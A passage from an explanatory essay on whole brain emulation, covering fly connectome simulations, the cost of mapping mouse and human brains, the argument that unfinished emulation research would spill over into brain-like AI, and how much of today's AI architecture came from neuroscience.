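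To test it, they activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired, and more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. It fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers randomly shuffled them, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

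The researchers also tested the model's predictions on live flies. The model predicted that switching on certain neurons, whose role in feeding nobody had established, would discourage feeding but not stop a fly that tasted strong sugar. When the researchers switched these neurons on with light, the flies behaved as predicted.

The model is often said to be 95% accurate. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, for instance, says that it predicted "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with this accuracy. The figure most likely comes from a much narrower experiment. Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region in live flies and recorded whether the proboscis lifted. They compared the results with whether MN9 fired when they activated the same neurons in the model.

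| | Proboscis lifted in live flies | It didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%). The paper reports only "greater than 90% accuracy". But 92 of the types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis.

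This is a real achievement for a model with one adjustable number, but it concerns one yes-or-no movement and doesn't show how well the model would predict what a fly does over the next minute. Schons writes that the model's firing rates and rhythms were in line with recordings from real flies, but Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Some of the model's mistakes come from what it leaves out. One type of neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. The researchers think it works by silencing a second neuron that normally holds back the feeding circuit. In the model every neuron is silent until something activates it, so there is nothing for Phantom to silence. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in live flies but also does nothing in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to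 make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. Apparently Usnea relies on neuropeptides, the same kind of chemical signal that makes the worm so hard to model.

### A fly with a body, and a fly that plays Doom

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to copy brains neuron by neuron, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Alex Wissner-Gross, one of its founders, called the fly the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, now works at Eon.

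Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the publicity. The team connected the 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends signals from the body's simulated senses to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons, and uses that activity to direct the body.

| What the fly does | What comes from the brain model | What the team added |
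|---|---|---|
| Walks | Activity in one type of neuron sets the speed | Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs |
| Turns | Two types of neuron set the direction | The team chose how sharply a given level of activity turns the body |
| Cleans its antennae | Touch neurons activate the brain's grooming circuit | Virtual dust triggers the touch neurons, and a controller moves the legs |
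| Eats | Sugar neurons activate MN9 | The team linked MN9 to feeding |
| Sees | A separate model, built from wiring and training, sends signals into the brain model | So far they have little effect on what the fly does |

The brain model therefore helps select the fly's actions, and other software generates the movements. In a real fly, over a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where further circuits coordinate the legs. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon had no wiring diagram for those circuits. Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for studying how the brain directs movement. But the fly's natural motion, which probably impressed most viewers, came from the training.

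A virtual animal can move naturally without any of a real brain's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, which walks, flies and steers by sight. Its controller is an artificial network that the researchers trained on recordings of how real flies move.

The brain model had already produced the neural commands for two of the behaviours in the video, feeding and grooming, in 2024, without a body. The new part is the loop, in which the fly's movements change what it senses next. Repeating the shuffling test could show how much the wiring contributes to this loop. If a fly with scrambled connections still found the food, the wiring would be contributing little. Eon's account reports no such test, but it does say that the result doesn't prove structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and that learning, hunger and hormones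 are largely missing.

A newer map, of a male fly's complete central nervous system, includes the missing nerve cord. The Janelia Research Campus, Google and the University of Cambridge published it in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest map so far by number of neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that people spent 44 person-years checking it.

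Within a week, programmers had connected simulations of this nervous system to video games. The best known is Alex Wormuth's version of *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. His program turns the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for about 4,100 of the fly's visual neurons. It lets the activity spread through the network and translates the response into turning, moving and shooting. When the character gets hurt, the program stimulates two neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that real flies use to learn from punishment.

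The fly plays *Doom* badly and, according to Infobae, still hadn't survived after thousands of rounds. Wormuth told Business Standard (*From dancing to playing poker*, 2026) that it had killed an enemy, but that he didn't think it had learned that killing enemies was the point. Jessica Paquette connected the same map to *Super Mario 64*, and her video shows Mario repeatedly jumping into a wall.

Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, takes such demonstrations as evidence that a mapped brain can process arbitrary inputs and make useful decisions, which seems too generous. As IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out, the programmers chose which neurons would control which buttons, and their choices don't match how a fly controls its body. Almost any large network would make Mario do something if you connected its output to the controls.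 Other programmers have had simulated flies park a car and solve a Rubik's Cube. Real flies don't solve Rubik's Cubes, so the solution must have come from whatever the programmer added.

Eon's fly depends more on its wiring than these do, because real flies use the same sugar-sensing neurons and the same motor neuron to eat. It would be more useful to use the new map to simulate the nerve cord as well, and see whether its own circuits can move a virtual fly's legs without a trained controller.

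### Mice and men

The largest complete wiring diagram so far is the male fly's, and nobody has one for a mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would cost $200 to 300 million for imaging and a further $7 to 21 billion for human proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, because of expansion microscopy, better tracing software and a technique that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured labels. Both estimates are projections, since no one has yet carried out a project of this size.

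In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had nearly ten million neurons, with realistic branching shapes, and 26 billion synapses. Without a mouse connectome to copy, the team placed the connections using data pooled from many animals, so the simulation didn't reproduce any individual mouse's cortex. It was an important test of the software and the machine, but it didn't see, make decisions or produce any behavior.

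Other researchers had made much larger promises. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and said in 2009 that he could build a human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice, with about 31,000 neurons. The neurons were detailed, but the team had recorded only a small fraction of the connections between them and used an algorithm to fill in the rest. The project ended in 2024.

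Markram also persuaded the European Union to back the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the whole human brain. It began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow goals and its management. Markram lost control of the project, and his successors turned it mainly into a provider of brain atlases, shared computing and software. It had spent about 600 million euros when it finished in 2023. Its researchers had produced a detailed atlas and models that may help surgeons locate the source of a patient's epilepsy, but they had not simulated a human brain.

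Markram's projects never really tested whether large brain simulations work, because they tried to simulate brains that nobody had mapped, and a bigger computer couldn't supply the missing measurements. Eon faces the same problem. It plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but even on Schons's optimistic schedule, the map alone would take five years. If Eon meets its deadline, it will probably have had to guess most of the wiring.

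The largest simulation so far also uses guessed wiring. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that they simulated about five minutes of brain activity, at 1/120th of real speed. They derived the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show a single neuron. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, when the true number is in the thousands. The simulation can't contain that author's memories or skills, because an MRI scan doesn't record them.

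### What a human scan would involve

The information in a brain's wiring would fit on hardware that people already own. On top of the 37 bits that identify the neuron a synapse leads to, allow roughly another 60 for its strength, its type and its position on the receiving cell, and each synapse needs about 100 bits. For 170 trillion synapses, that makes

170 trillion × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes,

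which is around a hundred large hard drives. Adding 1,000 bits for the properties of each neuron increases the total by less than 1%. The figure of 100 bits is a guess, and it would be too low if a synapse's behaviour depends on the state of many separate molecules. But even ten times as much data wouldn't be hard to store.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. That is about a million times the size of the wiring data extracted from them, so software would have to process and discard the images as they came off the microscopes.

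A human brain is about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse was based on 20 electron microscopes working for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years, and the imaging alone would cost roughly $500 billion to $700 billion. At the recent zebrafish price of $100 a neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

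Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, because light microscopes cost less and the best designs are fast. The leading method for tracing every neuron in expanded tissue covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year with one ordinary microscope, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Newer microscopes are more than fifty times faster, which would reduce this to about 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of perhaps a few billion dollars. However, they can't yet image synapses clearly enough at that speed, and nobody has run a pipeline anywhere near that large.

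Whichever method researchers use, the scan destroys the brain. If they found out afterwards that they should have labelled one more protein, they couldn't scan the same brain again, so they would have to find such mistakes in mice first.

### A brain that can't learn

Even with a perfect scan and good enough formulas for how neurons fire, the model would still need the rules of plasticity. Without them, it might respond sensibly to a question, but it could never get better at a job.

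Some people have lost part of their ability to learn. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his intelligence was mostly intact, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords. He could also still learn new movements with practice, and his synapses still made the rapid adjustments that normal thinking seems to need. A model with completely fixed connections would have neither ability, so it would be more impaired than he was. Few employers would think even Molaison could do most of the intellectual work a person can do, so by that standard a human emulation that can't learn isn't AGI.

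Neuroscientists have formulas for plasticity. In a common one, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. These formulas describe what happens when an experimenter stimulates neurons in a fixed pattern. No one knows whether they also hold when an animal is going about its day. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same synapses in fine detail for hours or days in an intact brain, but the methods that show a synapse's structure and molecules in that detail require dead tissue.

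Researchers could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in many different ways, and examine each batch at a different moment. Enough of these experiments might show how each type of neuron changes in each situation. Nobody knows whether that would take a million measurements or a hundred million, or whether neurons in a dish change as they do in a brain.

The *Doom* fly is a small example of the difficulty. According to PlayGround.ru, its punishment signal alters about 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where real flies learn within minutes to associate a smell with a shock. Although the fly's nervous system is the most completely mapped of its size, an earlier version of the model failed a test of simple conditioning, and Wormuth says there is no evidence that the current one is learning to survive. The fault could lie in parts of the model other than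 these connections.

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one could cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. At the price he gives for mapping a mouse brain, mapping a human brain would cost about $240 billion, so he is assuming that scanning will become several times cheaper again. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this as much as people expect, because so much of the work is preparing and imaging tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

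## Would unfinished brain emulation produce a different, brain-like AI first?

Anyone who sets out to copy a human brain will spend decades with only partial results, such as models of single neurons, learning rules for some synapses, a working emulation of a fly brain and perhaps one of a mouse brain. According to the spillover argument, AI engineers would use these results long before anyone finished the copy, so the first AGI to come out of emulation research would be brain-like AI rather than a copy of a human brain.

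The argument depends on brain emulation requiring more knowledge than brain-like AI does. A copy of Marie Curie would need her memories, her temper and her French, while a machine that does chemistry might need only the way her cortex learned. Researchers will probably work out the brain's parts one at a time, so they are likely to know enough to build such a machine before they can copy a person. A company that could use the parts would have little reason to wait for a full emulation.

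Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He saw reasons to want emulation before other kinds of AI, but warned that people who pushed for it might get brain-like AI instead, which he considered the least safe kind. He called the general problem technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to lead to another. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reports Bostrom's conclusion that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, to avoid brain-like AI.

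The worry predates the book. In 2011 the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, held a two-day workshop after its annual Singularity Summit. The participants thought brain-like AI would probably arrive before emulation. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if de novo AI came first, but their best guess was still that humanity should not speed up emulation, because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to make them safe. The institute accepted that the same reasoning counts against speeding up ordinary AI research. These were the guesses of a small group, and according to the workshop's own report, the method of collecting them had many shortcomings.

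One reader of that report doubted that brain-like AI would come first, because someone can understand transistors perfectly and still be far from writing a chess program, and a perfect model of a neuron might leave engineers just as far from AGI. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, and that engineers have a working example of how to put them together. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on people being able to learn from the example, and Jonas and Kording's experiment with the 6502 chip suggests that this may be hard.

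### Eth's three pathways

Eth compared the routes to AGI by asking what each one requires.

| Pathway | What it needs |
|---|---|
| De novo AI | Computing power and AI research |
| Brain-like AI | Computing power and a conceptual understanding of the brain |
| Whole brain emulation | Computing power, detailed knowledge of the brain, and probably nanoscale probes |

Eth proposes the probes as a way to get emulation before brain-like AI. They would be small enough to measure activity inside a synapse, and would do so in a living brain at a great many synapses at once. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, and because cells in a dish may behave differently from those in a living brain. Better probes should help emulation more than brain-like AI, since developers of brain-like AI could do without such detail and fill any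 gaps in their understanding with their own algorithms.

Probes would also help brain-like AI arrive before de novo AI, which Eth doesn't want. He answers that the two races are probably not equally close. Suppose emulation and brain-like AI would arrive three years apart, and de novo AI twenty years before or after both. Probes that shift each race by five years could then put emulation ahead of brain-like AI without changing whether de novo AI comes first.

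This argument works only if the probes would help emulation more than brain-like AI. A device that can watch synapses change in a living brain would be the best tool yet for discovering how the brain learns, which is what builders of brain-like AI would most like to know. Eth doesn't show that people working on emulation would gain more from it. Nine years later, no one has such probes. The advances since then have mostly been in slicing and imaging dead brains, the approach Sandberg and Bostrom favoured and Eth doubted would be enough.

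Eth also disagreed with Bostrom about why the order matters. Bostrom argued that de novo AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, so a world that builds emulations first has to survive two dangerous changes instead of one. Eth replied that emulated researchers, thinking faster than we do, would have a better chance of getting through the second change safely.

### Which ingredient arrives last

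Emulation needs fast enough computers, good enough scans and good enough models of how neurons work. Robin Hanson has argued that how abruptly emulation arrives will depend on which of these is ready last. The order in which they are ready also affects whether anyone uses ideas from the brain to build a different kind of AI before emulation works.

If computing power comes last, researchers will have a scan and accurate neuron models but no machine big enough to run them. Eth points out that emulation probably needs more computing power than brain-like AI, because it has to reproduce details that an engineer could leave out. A machine too small to emulate a person might therefore already be running AI built from the same knowledge. Researchers would also have had years to emulate small brains and parts of large ones, and to learn which details matter. Brain-like AI would very likely come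 first, and the change would be gradual, because computing power gets cheaper at a fairly predictable rate and the first emulations would be slow and expensive.

This order now looks unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo cited earlier, estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for at least a thousand emulations if the chips ran nothing else.

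If scanning is the last technology emulation needs, researchers will already know how neurons work and learn from studying small animals and cells in dishes. Whether engineers could use that knowledge to build AGI without a human scan depends on where human intelligence comes from. If Byrnes is right that it comes mostly from a fairly uniform cortex, they could build a network that follows the brain's learning rules and train it, without copying anyone's wiring. If much of it lies in wiring that evolution laid down, they would need scans too, and emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI. Brain-like AI seems more likely to come first, though less clearly than if computing is the last technology to arrive.

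The first human emulation could then have large effects quickly, because the computers to run many copies would already exist. But preparations for it would be hard to miss, because by the memo's estimate a one-year scan would employ 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

If knowledge of neurons comes last, the scans and computers will already exist. Hanson considers this the most abrupt case. One discovery about how synapses change could make a stored scan work, and soon afterwards every other stored scan, because according to the memo most differences between people probably lie in their wiring and not in these rules. Copying the brain also has its best chance of coming first in this case. The discovery would give the missing knowledge to both the people copying a brain and those building brain-like AI, but the first group would only have to run their scan, while the second would still have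 to work out which parts of the brain to borrow.

But it's doubtful that anyone would have paid for a human scan before good neuron models could show whether it had recorded the right things. The knowledge may also come in pieces. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay apparently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that developers with good scans but incomplete neuron models would probably fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting whatever they hadn't measured until the model performed well. It is much easier to find settings that make a model capable than ones that make it human, so they would end up with a capable machine that was only partly like a person. Researchers trying to copy a brain could accidentally build brain-like AI this way.

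Computing power is currently closest to ready, understanding of the rules of plasticity is furthest behind, and scanning is in between. The last case is therefore the most relevant, though probably in its gradual version, where partial knowledge accumulates for years. In that version, AI engineers would borrow from the brain before an emulation is finished, provided the partial knowledge is useful to them.

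### Data without explanations

Much of the work towards emulation consists of collecting data, and a wiring diagram doesn't by itself explain how a brain works. Byrnes makes this point in the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He agrees that a project to build true human emulations would probably be harmful, but defends mapping brains. Thousands of small studies have already examined the repeating circuits of the cortex, so he doubts that a map of a whole brain would tell AI developers much about how the cortex learns. A map would also mainly record what an animal knows, while he thinks the important thing for AGI is how the animal works out something new.

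Byrnes thinks maps would be much more useful for studying the older structures that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. These structures contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year, so finishing would take centuries at this rate. He wants to use that knowledge to give AI better motives, and he thinks it would do little to make AI more capable.

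Another commenter points out that developers can read every number inside a language model, and this still hasn't produced a theory of intelligence. Both this comparison and the 6502 experiment support Byrnes's view.

The essay gives two replies. The first is that engineers can use things they don't understand. Someone could take an emulated mouse brain, multiply its cortex many times over and train the result. Nobody knows whether that would produce anything intelligent, but large language models show that developers can train something useful without a theory of intelligence. The second is that an emulation team's tools can be reused even if the team has no theory to pass on. A team might promise to copy the whole brain and learn nothing on the way, but if it can copy a whole brain, it can copy a piece of cortex, and so can anyone who hires its staff.

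The most practical plans for emulation are also the most likely to help AI developers, which is awkward for people who favour emulation. The less understanding emulation requires, the fewer principles AI developers can learn from it. But proposals to make emulation easier usually involve understanding the brain better, for example by modelling one small circuit well and reusing the model across the cortex.

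Some commenters think none of this matters, because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The essay's author replies that the case for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something important that those companies' systems can't. If so, a nearly finished emulation would probably have much of that ability, and the companies could copy it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want them because they would be people, with a person's loyalties and scruples. A company that only wants a more capable machine has less reason to copy those traits.

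### How much would it speed up AI?

An appendix to the memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. The memo appeared on the forum LessWrong under the account name djbinder, according to PulseAugur, an AI news summary site. Djbinder says that the ideas are his or her own, but that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished than the main text.

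The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for:

365 days × 3% × 7% ≈ 0.8 days

The date of AGI doesn't change how much difference the $100 million makes. If AGI is twice as far away, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is half as large a share of all the neuroscience done by then.

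The 3% is a judgement based on two comparisons. The memo sorts the major inventions in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience, and puts neuroscience's contribution at about 20% on a generous reading of the whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. It also puts funding for neuroscience concerned with computation at perhaps 2% of what companies and governments spend on AI research, and argues that if the field contributed far more than that, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding it. The memo gives zero as the most likely value, and raises the average to 3% to allow for surprises.

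The memo's high estimate is about four days. This assumes a 20% chance per decade that ordinary AI research gets stuck and neuroscience supplies the missing idea, saving five years. The expected saving is therefore one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%.

The appendix contains some careless mistakes. It labels the result as days "per year of AI timeline", although the number of years cancels out in its own reasoning. The memo also gives three different figures for annual spending on neuroscience, from $0.5 billion to $2–4 billion. The answer ranges from about a quarter of a day to about two days depending on the figure used, so these mistakes don't change the conclusion much.

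A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a dollar of emulation research as equal to a dollar of ordinary neuroscience, contrary to the spillover argument. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to give AI developers anything dangerous soon, but says that emulation research is different because it aims directly at getting the brain's abilities into a computer. Still, emulation research would have to be nearly 500 times as useful to AI, dollar for dollar, for $100 million of it to speed up AI by a year.

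The average can also mislead, because a gain of 0.8 days might mean that every such project saves about a day, or that one in about 2,400 saves five years and the rest save nothing. The second seems closer to how discoveries happen. The past record is also little help in estimating what a half-finished human emulation would be worth, because nobody has ever had one. The memo gives good reason to think that a modest programme of brain mapping won't noticeably speed up AI, but it provides much less evidence about a large project that gets most of the way to emulating a human brain.

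### What has changed since 2014

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to reconsider emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) notes that people had worried about emulation research helping AI developers without making AI safer, but had reached no consensus. The workshop's summary leaves the question open, and says the case for speeding up emulation holds only if AGI is not very close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a lot, and the effort would not create other dangers.

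In 2011, the workshop's reason for not pursuing emulation was time. By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner, and some saw this as a reason to speed up emulation work, so that software based on human minds might exist before dangerous AGI. If AGI is coming soon anyway, spillover from that work would do less harm, but there would also be less time to finish an emulation.

The participants voted to give $3,000 to a survey of scanning methods, $2,000 to a plan for emulating the simplest possible set of neurons, and $1,000 to a study of how brain-computer interfaces might make AI safer. None of these projects would test whether emulation research helps AI developers. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, suggested that a human brain could be uploaded within five years, and that every synapse could be scanned in one year for under $100 million. More than three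 years later, nobody has mapped even a mouse's brain.

One premise of the spillover argument, that partial emulations would come long before complete ones, has held up well. There is much less evidence that AI engineers would use them. Programmers have connected a fly's nervous system to *Doom*, but no one seems to have reported connecting it to anything that does useful work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be true, but it means the argument is still a prediction. People are at least trying. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

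Another premise, that brain research might decide which kind of AGI comes first, is out of date. Language models have improved enormously without needing further advances in brain research. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If both forecasts are roughly right, unfinished emulation might still produce brain-like AI before it produces an emulated person, but some other kind of AI will probably have reached AGI by then.

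That could change if governments stopped ordinary AI research. According to the memo, a worldwide halt is the one situation in which emulation might matter much for safety, because researchers would have time to finish it. But spillover would also do the most harm then, because brain research might be one of the few remaining sources of new ideas for AI developers. A treaty that banned training larger language models but exempted brain emulation would give anyone who wanted to keep building AGI a good reason to call their work emulation.

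## How much of today's AI was taken from the brain?

Neuroscientists often argue that brain research will supply AI's next important idea because it supplied the earlier ones. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the major leaps in AI to neuroscience, including the attention mechanism at the core of today's language models. But the main components of current systems differ a good deal in how much they draw on brain research. Engineers might base a method on a discovery about neurons, or they might invent it some other way and borrow only a term from neuroscience to describe it.

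### Artificial neurons

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch. It counts how many of its inputs are on and fires if the count reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both are on, which is the logical operation "and". Lowering the threshold to one gives "or". McCulloch and Pitts also included inhibitory inputs, which stop the neuron from firing, and showed that networks of these switches could compute logical functions.

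Their neurons couldn't learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which gives each input an adjustable weight. It learned to sort simple patterns by changing its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer.

The units in a language model still work roughly like this. Each one multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. This idea came from a heavily simplified version of 1940s neuroscience. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman pointed out in *Science* in 2019 that these networks leave out almost everything we know about neurons, including their branching input fibres, the many types of inhibitory cell, and the connections that run back from later stages of the cortex to earlier ones. He therefore found the networks' success surprising. Their success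 suggests that engineers can ignore most of the biology for the tasks these networks do well, though they may still need some of it for other tasks.

Even technology that borrowed ideas from the brain may not resemble it much. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that John von Neumann drew on what little he knew about the brain when he set out the basic design of the modern computer in 1945. Ordinary laptops descend from that design, but nobody thinks they work like brains.

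### Convolutional networks

Engineers took much more from neuroscience when they developed convolutional networks, which for years were the standard way to recognise images. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats shapes on a screen. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired only for an edge at a certain angle in a certain place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at a certain angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that detect the same angle in neighbouring places.

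The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a program in 1980. One layer of his network checked every position in the image for small patterns, and the next signalled whether each pattern had appeared anywhere nearby. Further pairs of layers combined strokes into shapes and shapes into whole characters. If someone wrote a digit slightly to the left, different units in the first layer responded, but the last layer gave the same answer. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. A much larger one won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, which convinced most AI researchers to take neural networks seriously.

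Neuroscience supplied the central idea for convolutional networks, but engineers changed it. A convolutional network stores one copy of each pattern detector and uses it everywhere in the image. A brain can't do this because its synapses are physically separate, so it has to develop the detectors for each location individually.

Zador and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it took decades to get from Hubel and Wiesel's discovery to modern image recognition because few people knew both neuroscience and engineering. This shortage may have contributed, but Fukushima had the basic design by 1980. The 2012 network also needed more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, which Fukushima didn't have.

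Engineers later found that they could do without the borrowed structure. In 2020 a team at Google built an image recogniser with no convolutional layers. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of a similar size when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on about 300 million. The structure Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat's brain seems to be most useful to engineers when they don't have many pictures.

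### Backpropagation

Suppose a network with many layers reads a 7 as a 1. Something has to determine which of its millions of weights should change, and by how much. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight w by

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

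where E is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error.

Nobody discovered backpropagation by studying the brain. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it meant for AI, but this doesn't mean they learned the method from the brain.

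Many neuroscientists have doubted that a brain could use backpropagation. The error signals would have to travel back through connections that exactly match the forward ones, and brains don't have such connections. Changing one synapse would also require information about errors many layers away, whereas real synapses seem to change mainly in response to the two neurons they connect.

Researchers have partly answered both objections. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the errors back through fixed, random connections, and the network still learned, because its forward weights gradually changed until the random signals became useful. Other groups have approximated backpropagation with rules that use only information available at each synapse. Hassabis and colleagues found this work promising. But in 2018 Lillicrap, Hinton and others found that several of these methods did much worse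 than ordinary backpropagation on harder image-recognition tasks. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) still describes backpropagation as non-biological.

If someone eventually shows that brains do something similar, that would be an important discovery about brains, but it wouldn't change where AI got its main learning method.

### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

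In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards for some of them, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. Developers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and to improve language models after they have learned from text.

The idea came from psychologists who studied animal behavior. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes they could open by working a latch, and found that they escaped faster with practice. Later psychologists found that animals learn mainly when something surprises them. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because it already expected the food.

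In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on findings like these to develop an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. The algorithm also had a precedent in computing, a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel in the 1950s that rated each position and then corrected the rating using later positions in the game. A program like this can learn before the game ends, because it can use each prediction to correct the one before.

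Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the prediction error at time t as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward received at time t, V(t) is the total reward predicted from then on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than predicted, δ is positive, and the learner raises its prediction by some fraction of δ. If they turn out worse, it lowers it.

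Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and let the monkey correct its prediction by half of each error. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so assume it predicts no reward beforehand. Once the light is on, it predicts a reward of V, which starts at 0.

- **The light comes on.** There is no juice yet, so the error is 0 + V − 0, which is V.
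- **The juice arrives and the trial ends.** The error is 1 + 0 − V, which is 1 − V.

On the first trial V is 0, so the light causes no surprise and the juice produces an error of 1. The monkey raises V to 0.5 and starts the next trial with that value.

| | V | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
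| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but the juice doesn't come | 1 | 1 | −1 |

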